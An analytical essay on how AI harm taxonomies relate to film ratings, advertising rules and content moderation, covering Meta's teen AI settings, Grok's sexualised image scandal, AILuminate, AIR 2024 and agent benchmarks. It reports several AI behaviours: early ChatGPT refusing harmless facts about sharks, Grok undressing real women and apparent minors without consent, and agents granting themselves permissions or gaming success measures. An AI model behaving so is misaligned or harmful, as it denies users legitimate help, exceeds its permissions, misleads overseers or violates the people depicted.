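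Three days later, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) described more of Meta's rules for its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies but not romance. Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with characters altogether. The ban on romance can't have come from PG-13, because teenage love stories are common in PG-13 films.

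In January 2026 Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

### The film association's objections

The Motion Picture Association said Meta had not contacted it before the announcement. On October 28, the association's lawyers sent Meta a letter demanding that it "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from film ratings, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*.

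The association's legal argument was that PG-13 is a registered certification mark, a kind of trademark that shows buyers a product has met the owner's standard. McCarty, writing for the review site Movieguide, quotes the association's claim to an exclusive right to use the mark in commerce. The association also argued that Meta could not be "guided by" PG-13 without following the rating process, in which parents watch a whole film. Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated filters instead. The association predicted in its letter that people unhappy with Meta's automated decisions would begin to doubt film ratings too, according to The Washington Times (2025).

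Stone replied that Meta had "never claimed Instagram content would be assessed by the MPA's ratings board" (quoted in TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*). Meta said it knew social media differed from films and had made the change to support parents.

The argument about trust is strong, because a parent who finds something vile on a "PG-13" account may not know or care who chose it. The argument about process is weaker, because Meta, like the raters, had a way to predict parents' views. Parents around the world had given it more than three million ratings of real Instagram posts.

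In September 2025 Meta also asked American and British parents to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Fewer than 2 percent of the posts drew objections from a majority of parents. That is encouraging, but a post that 49 percent of parents objected to would have counted as acceptable, and the review did not cover conversations with chatbots.

In December Meta changed its wording from "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association reached an agreement on March 31, 2026, after months of negotiation that involved a mediator, according to Finnegan, the association's law firm. Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 and to publish a disclaimer that the association neither rates Instagram's content nor endorses its settings, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References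 for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026).

Meta kept the same content rules, so the agreement changed how the company described the setting but not what teenagers could see. In April, Meta extended the setting to more countries and used the new wording in its announcement, *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026).

### The case for a familiar label

Meta told Najib (2025), in *Instagram announces new PG-13 content standards for teen users*, that it wanted "to really speak the language of parents". This is a good reason to use a film rating. Meta's full chatbot rules filled more than 200 pages, and parents learned their contents only because of a journalist. Even a parent with the document would probably not read it, but almost any American parent has some idea of what PG-13 means.

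In an Ipsos survey that Meta commissioned, 95 percent of American parents of teenagers thought the new settings would be helpful, and 90 percent said the settings would make it easier to understand what their children were likely to see on Instagram. These answers measure parents' confidence in the settings but not whether they understand what the settings allow. Researchers could test that by showing parents a set of posts and chatbot conversations, asking which ones they expected the 13+ setting to allow, and comparing their answers with what it did allow.

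The label probably works best for Instagram's videos, which resemble short films and are the same for every viewer. It is a poorer guide to pictures that users make of other people and to private conversations.

### How Grok came to undress people

xAI added a "spicy" mode to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in August 2025. The mode could produce adult content, including full nudity. Within days, Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, described reports that it made explicit clips of real celebrities.

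Grok also has an account on X, Musk's social network, where users can ask it to alter a picture and it posts the result publicly. In December, users increasingly asked it to undress women in other people's photos, with requests as simple as "put her in a bikini". On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

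Two non-profit groups also analysed the pictures. Bouchaud (2026) published *Grok Unleashed* for the European group AI Forensics, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the work of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in Britain. Their results differ partly because they counted different things:

| Estimate | Period | Images analysed | What counted | Result |
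|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000, chosen at random | Men, women or children in sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexual-looking fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |

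All three used AI models to sort the images. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and Conger and colleagues reviewed a selection. In a separate 24-hour count, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that number up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in the period:

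101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Because 101 is a small count, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image in the sample was classified correctly. Bouchaud reported that 2 percent of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes people in any kind of clothing. When he examined those images by hand, he found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

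xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualising children, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out. For these pictures, then, the taxonomy had the right category and xAI failed to enforce it.

None of the estimates measured consent. They could count a woman who asked Grok to put her own photo in a swimsuit the same as a woman whose harasser had asked. The best indirect evidence is Bouchaud's finding that about 95 percent of messages to Grok were replies to posts, nearly always someone else's. That figure covers ordinary questions as well as image requests, which made up about a quarter or more of the messages.

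People in the pictures have complained more directly. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, told Fortune (2026) that users had made explicit pictures from photos on her profile, including some that she said showed her as a minor. Another woman wrote to Grok, "I didn't give you my permission."

### xAI's restrictions and the R-rated standard

On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. St. Clair objected that this left it to victims to report the pictures and to the police to find who had made them. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also said it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

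The share of the pictures on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Conger and colleagues found that Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its own app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Apple privately threatened to remove the Grok app from its App Store, according to Social Media Today, which cited a letter from Apple to senators that NBC News had obtained. Apple's control of that store gives it some of the power over apps that the large cinema chains had over films rated NC-17.

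Musk had by then begun comparing Grok's limits to an R rating. RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship* describes an early version of the comparison. He said Grok's adult mode could show the bare upper bodies of imaginary adults but not of real people, and compared this to R-rated films on Apple TV.

On March 12, 2026, Musk posted a shorter rule: "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* quotes the post, and Reality Tea, another entertainment site, reports the same statement. Taken literally, the new rule drops the earlier conditions that the person be imaginary and an adult. Musk probably didn't mean to withdraw January's restrictions on pictures of real people, but a one-sentence post is a poor substitute for a written policy and leaves it unclear whether they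 still apply.

Loose rules are also good for business. In June 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) described a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

### What film ratings take for granted about consent

An actor in a nude scene has normally read the script and agreed to perform it. Contracts and the law deal with consent before a film reaches the raters, so the raters judge how explicit the scene is and have no category for consent.

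Many of Grok's pictures were not very explicit by film standards. A PG film can show a woman in a bikini, so a filter that applied Musk's R-rated rule perfectly would have allowed a large share of the images that caused the scandal. AI Forensics gives an example that is even less explicit by film standards, an AI-generated picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A film with that image could be rated G, but the picture could humiliate the woman and put her in danger.

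Grading by explicitness can also be too strict, because a very explicit picture of an invented adult could exceed an R rating without harming anyone. A developer therefore needs to ask separately how explicit a picture is and whether it shows a real person who has not agreed to it. Meta's internal standards partly did this. They required its AI to refuse requests for naked pictures of Taylor Swift, and they suggested responding to a request for a topless picture with one of her holding an enormous fish.

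Consent is hard for software to check, because a picture made with permission can look the same as one made without it. A generator can more easily detect that a user has uploaded a photograph of someone or typed a famous name. X's January rule relies on this kind of distinction and bans revealing edits of real people whether or not they agree. The rule also prevents people from making such pictures of themselves, as Musk had done, but that seems a small loss compared with what happened to the women.

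Films also go through human review before most people see them. The American ratings board handles two or three films a day on average, while Grok's account posted almost 490,000 pictures a day at the height of the scandal, too many for people to review first. Social networks can usually remove a user's post after someone complains, but AI Forensics argues that a company whose AI makes the picture also has to prevent harm in advance. Discussing Meta's chatbot rules, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek similarly said that producing troubling material differs morally from letting a user post it.

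### When a chatbot talks to a child

A film has the same lines for every viewer, but a chatbot's replies depend on what a child tells it. When a character in a PG-13 romance says, "Nobody understands me the way you do," a 14-year-old in the audience hears it said to another character. If a chatbot writes the same words to a lonely 14-year-old after weeks of private conversation, the romantic attention is directed at the child. The sentence still passes Meta's test, because it would not feel out of place in a PG-13 film. The romantic conversations that Meta's old rules allowed could also have passed if the language stayed mild, which is why Meta needed a separate rule against romance.

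A film can include a suicidal character and still be suitable for teenagers, but a teenager who tells a chatbot about wanting to die needs help. A film rating warns parents before the film starts and doesn't change with how a child is coping halfway through. Meta's AI characters are supposed to direct teenagers to expert support when appropriate. In July 2026 Meta also said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats with its AI suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

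Emotional dependence is harder still to detect by checking content, because it can develop over hundreds of harmless replies. Unlike a two-hour film, a chatbot is available all night. *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that a letter to Meta from Senator Markey's office cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions at least once and about half used them regularly. These figures show how many teenagers could be affected, but they don't measure how many have become dependent. To find that out, a company or researcher would have to look at patterns over time, such as whether a child had stopped seeing friends.

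Mosseri and Wang wrote that parents worry about who their teenagers interact with, what content they see and whether their time is well spent. A film rating covers only the content. Meta offered parents separate controls for the other two worries, including options to block particular characters and to limit app use to as little as 15 minutes a day.

In October 2026 Meta extended its parental controls to the separate Meta AI app. "13+" is the default there too, and parents can choose a stricter setting called Limited Content. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents can also see which topics their child has raised in the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves. The list of topics is a little like the short descriptor that comes with a film rating, except that parents see it after the conversation. A parent might learn that a daughter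 had asked about relationships, but not whether the chatbot had given her advice about a boy or role-played as a boy.

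## Taxonomies drawn from law, misuse and social research

Some AI harm taxonomies have documented origins in criminal law, regulation or research on people harmed by algorithms. They can be used to test whether the familiar categories could have arisen without borrowing from film or advertising.

### A list organised around crimes

The consortium MLCommons published an early version of AILuminate's taxonomy in April 2024. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe ten weeks of drafting, during which they reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They gave priority to categories that met at least one of three conditions:

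- Countries around the world widely recognise the harm as a crime. One reference was a set of model criminal codes for countries recovering from conflict.
- The harm poses an especially serious risk to society, as help with weapons of mass destruction does.
- The harm poses an especially serious risk to individuals, as the release of private information does.

None of these conditions concerns what might upset an audience. Vidgen and colleagues excluded encouragement of violence against fictional characters, because that harm cannot occur. They had no category for graphic violence in text but expected that pictures and video might need one.

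Besides legal sources, the group consulted more than ten sets of community guidelines from online platforms when compiling the list. Griffin found that platforms had written some of their rules with advertisers in mind, so an advertiser's preference could have reached AILuminate indirectly, though nobody has traced an example. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names NewsGuard, which rates news sites for advertisers, among the organisations whose staff have worked in the group, but does not specify what NewsGuard's staff contributed.

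The first full version, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, has twelve categories, and the benchmark still uses twelve:

| Physical hazards | Nonphysical hazards | Contextual hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Nonviolent crimes | Sexual content |
| Sex-related crimes | Hate | Specialised advice |
| Child sexual exploitation | Privacy | |
| Suicide and self-harm | Defamation | |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property | |

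Sex, violence, hate and self-harm all appear as categories, which supports the idea that different starting points lead to similar headings. The definitions resemble film ratings much less than the headings do, and swearing has no category.

### Sex, weapons and professional advice

Under AILuminate's rules, a chatbot may explain sex acts, describe sexual organs clinically and even encourage consensual sex. The rule on sexual content forbids pornography and erotic chat, so it tests for explicitness, much like a film rating. Unlike Musk's R-rated rule for Grok, the taxonomy separates explicit content from rape, harassment and the sharing of intimate images without consent, which it puts in another category. A company that leaves out the sexual content category therefore still has to prevent those harms.

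AILuminate's weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and powerful explosive weapons. GARM's arms and ammunition category was meant to keep brands away from a subject, whereas AILuminate allows a chatbot to share general knowledge about how people make or use these weapons, as long as it does not help anyone make one. A response that assembles public information into a plan can break this rule even if it reveals no secrets. Illegal gun-making falls under nonviolent crimes.

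The rule on specialised advice is odder because the people who label responses are told to ignore whether the advice is true. A response about medicine, law, money or voting passes if it warns that the advice may be unreliable. A chatbot could therefore pass after recommending the wrong dose of a drug with a disclaimer, and could fail for giving the correct closing time of a polling station without one.

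This seems to guard against complaints more than it protects patients. There is a practical case for it, since labellers without medical training can't reliably check a dose, and a warning may send someone to a doctor. But Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice.

The scoring also doesn't account for severity. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category, and the overall grade depends on the percentage of responses that break a rule. Help with nerve gas therefore counts the same as a libel towards the overall grade, although each category also gets its own grade. A chatbot that refused every prompt would probably get the top grade. Vidgen and colleagues recognised that needless refusals restrict free expression, but they lacked the resources to measure such refusals.

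AILuminate's first full version also left out social bias, environmental damage and any harm that builds up over a long conversation. Its rules were written to fit American cultural norms and had no public comment period.

### What companies prohibit and governments regulate

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* draws on a wider range of rules. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They went through each document line by line, recorded the risks it named and merged the ones that overlapped. They then sorted the resulting 314 entries into 45 categories and four large groups:

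| Group | Examples | Categories | Detailed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | Hacking; advice in regulated professions | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety | Violence, hate, sexual content, child harm, self-harm | 17 | 79 |
| Societal | Fraud, defamation, political manipulation | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights | Privacy, discrimination, other crimes | 8 | 145 |

The content safety group contains the familiar list, so its share of the entries is a rough upper limit on how much of company policy concerns depicted content. That share is 79 of 314, or 25 percent. But 132 of the legal entries come from combining terms, such as pairing each of 20 protected characteristics with each form of discrimination. Without those entries, the share is 79 of 182, or 43 percent.

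Counting categories avoids most of this problem. Companies' policies cover 44 of the 45 categories, all except harm to workers, and 17 of those 44 (39 percent) concern content safety. The share concerning depicted harm must be smaller, because the content safety group also includes harassment and the sexual abuse of children, which injure real people. These figures measure the variety of companies' concerns, not how much text each policy devotes to them.

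Companies agree about content more than these shares suggest. Four of the seven categories that appear most often in their policies belong to content safety: harassment, celebrating suffering, sexual content for money and child sexual abuse. By contrast, the paper lists ten categories that appear in the government rules of all three jurisdictions, including automated decisions, privacy and discrimination, and none of them belongs to content safety.

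This makes AI regulation an unlikely source for companies' familiar categories, and OpenAI's rules on sex and violence predate most of it. Ordinary criminal law is still a possible source. A government that has already banned child abuse images has little need to ban them again in an AI law.

Regulation probably shaped company policy in China. DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies in the study, cover more than 90 percent of the risk categories in China's rules for generative AI. The paper describes some of the resulting prohibitions, such as one on "subverting state power", as censorship. Hollywood's 1927 list also came largely from what government censors already demanded.

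Two of the rarest categories are directly relevant to what AI taxonomies inherited from film and advertising. Only DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited offensive language, although film raters and GARM both had rules on swearing. About 18 months before the Grok scandal began, only Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, specifically prohibited nudity without consent. Companies that made only text models had less reason to mention it, but OpenAI and Google had image generators too.

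OpenAI removed its prohibition on depicting violence from its usage policies in January 2024, but its moderation filter still has a category for violence.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the taxonomy to look for gaps in three safety benchmarks. The broadest covered 32 of the 45 categories, and none covered automated decisions, discrimination or nonconsensual nudity.

They then sent 5,694 risky prompts to 22 models. The models refused hate speech most consistently and were much less likely to refuse requests for professional advice, automated decisions or political persuasion. When asked whether an applicant qualified for credit, most gave a decision without warning against using it in real life. These results fit the idea that developers trained their models mainly on the familiar harms. But refusal is a crude measure here because, unlike writing hate speech, assessing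 a loan application is ordinary work for a bank.

### Starting from the people harmed

A letter refusing someone a loan can be perfectly polite, so a filter for harmful content would find nothing wrong with it. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, would count a system's refusals as a harm if it unfairly denied loans to people of one race. They define harm as the bad experiences that result from using a system in the world. From 172 papers and other documents, they derived five types:

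- Representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a social group.
- Allocative harm deprives people of money or opportunities, such as jobs and housing.
- Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups, as speech recognition can.
- Interpersonal harm damages relations between people, for example through harassment.
- Social-system harm affects society as a whole, for example by increasing inequality.

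In this taxonomy, a content filter can itself cause harm. Shelby and colleagues list demonetisation as a possible economic loss and note that it falls disproportionately on queer and transgender creators and creators of colour. They also cite toxicity classifiers that penalise mentions of disability. GARM's framework has no category for a creator who loses income because a classifier misread a title.

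The five types partly reflect how Shelby and colleagues searched the literature. They looked for papers containing "allocative harm" and "representational harm", and both terms became main headings. They also acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect European and American academic views and leave out much of what affected communities have written.

Such a taxonomy is harder to turn into a filter. Unequal lending, like an image generator's bias about chief executives, shows up only across many cases, so finding it requires records of lending decisions and the people they affected. Eight of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google, but the company's cloud service scores one text at a time.

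### Moderators who moved to AI companies

People who moved from social media companies to AI companies link the two fields more directly. According to IST's *Dave Willner*, Willner joined Facebook in 2008, became one of its original moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He later became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, the usual name for the department that handles abuse and content rules.

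In a Harvard talk published by Iyer (2024, *Transcript*), Willner said that methods of controlling AI models have "a lot of shared DNA" with content moderation. Developers train a model on examples of good and bad answers, which someone must first sort, and they add filters that check what users send and what the model replies. Both tasks require the same kind of sorting that moderators do for posts.

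Willner also gave an example of how a rule about violence can go wrong. OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to help people plan violence, in order to prevent injury, and not to describe violence graphically, which concerns depicted harm. After this training, early ChatGPT would not give users facts about sharks.

Willner had seen people make similar mistakes at Facebook. When the company first hired moderators in India to remove nudity and anything else "sexually explicit", they took down photographs of couples kissing and holding hands. In another exercise, twelve experienced employees agreed only about 40 percent of the time on which images to report as child sexual abuse. Willner concluded that people argue too much about a platform's values and too little about whether anyone can apply its rules consistently. His point is useful, but applying a category more consistently doesn't make it suitable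 for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team similarly recalls that the work felt like "speed-running the last fifteen years of content moderation decisions", meaning that the team faced all of social media's old dilemmas at once. The essay argues that platforms spent those years on the wrong question, whether to keep or remove a post, and that AI developers repeat the mistake when they rely on filters that can only allow or block a request.

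Some of the platforms' best methods did not transfer to chatbots. A social network can spot a misinformation campaign from how quickly accounts share a post, without judging what it says. A private conversation with a chatbot has no sharing pattern to analyze, so developers depend more on the words themselves. This may be another reason AI companies use content categories.

The author now works at Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots' answers using standards set by outside experts, and so has an interest in arguing that filters are not enough. Still, both insiders describe the same inheritance from platforms. Neither traces a rule to film ratings or advertisers, although the essay notes that platforms apply separate standards to advertising.

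Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that Google moved 90 percent of an AI ethics team into its trust and safety department.

### The quarrel over the word "safety"

Researchers who feared that AI could cause human extinction had long called their work "AI safety". When companies began using the term for chatbot rules too, some of those researchers objected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different problems and so need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on extinction risk, advised people to name the specific danger, such as deepfakes.

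Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the confusion "purposeful" and said it helped people who wanted more diversity in AI-generated pictures. Albergotti worried that if safety came to include such politically divisive subjects, work on preventing nuclear or biological disasters would lose support.

A related complaint, that safety has come to mean protecting a company from embarrassment, is partly true. Google Cloud's advice on safe chatbots, for example, covers answers that endorse a competitor. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, described AILuminate as "business value oriented" in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). But he also defined its subject as hazards to users and hazards from them, and a company can have a commercial reason to prevent a real injury.

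Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made the opposite complaint to Albergotti, that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow "safety" to technical problems with future systems. She said the term had always had a broad meaning, which came from academic researchers and from trust and safety teams. She thought narrowing it risked neglecting fraud against older people, surveillance of workers and damage to young people's mental health. Yudkowsky suspected that people on her side of the argument were broadening the term to undermine work on extinction risk.

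The benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues examined give each side some support. HarmBench, which focuses on catastrophic risks, covered only 12 of the 45 categories, as Nelson might have predicted. But the broadest benchmark also omitted discrimination, so attention to catastrophe can't be the only reason for that omission. AILuminate's overall grade supports Yudkowsky and Aguirre, because it combines nerve gas and defamation in one number.

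MLCommons called its working group "AI Safety" in early 2024 but had renamed it "AI Risk and Reliability" by the time the group released the full benchmark.

### Lists for AI agents

The newest taxonomies cover agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking flights or running code. An agent can delete a customer's files without writing anything offensive, so a list of harmful content would not include this harm. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes the second version of the company's framework, which adds a section on failures of autonomy, such as an agent giving itself more permissions or gaming the measure of its success.

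MLCommons (2025) announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others would help develop a standard for agents. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, present a prototype benchmark that uses none of AILuminate's content categories. It tests in stages whether an agent can do a task, stay within it, protect confidential information, obey its user, cope with unusual events, resist attack and behave consistently. McGregor and colleagues chose principles over a list of risks so that buyers could judge how an agent might behave in situations the benchmark had not tested.

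To count as "controlled", an agent must ask its user before taking any serious or irreversible action, and the user must be able to stop it. An agent that helped a man harass his former wife could meet this standard, because the only consent required is his. The ladder covers malicious users at a later stage, "secure", which MLCommons plans to test only in agents that have passed the earlier ones. McGregor and colleagues defend that order as a way to save effort, since an agent that fails the earlier tests is seldom secure. But a company could start selling an agent before anyone had checked whether it would help an abuser.
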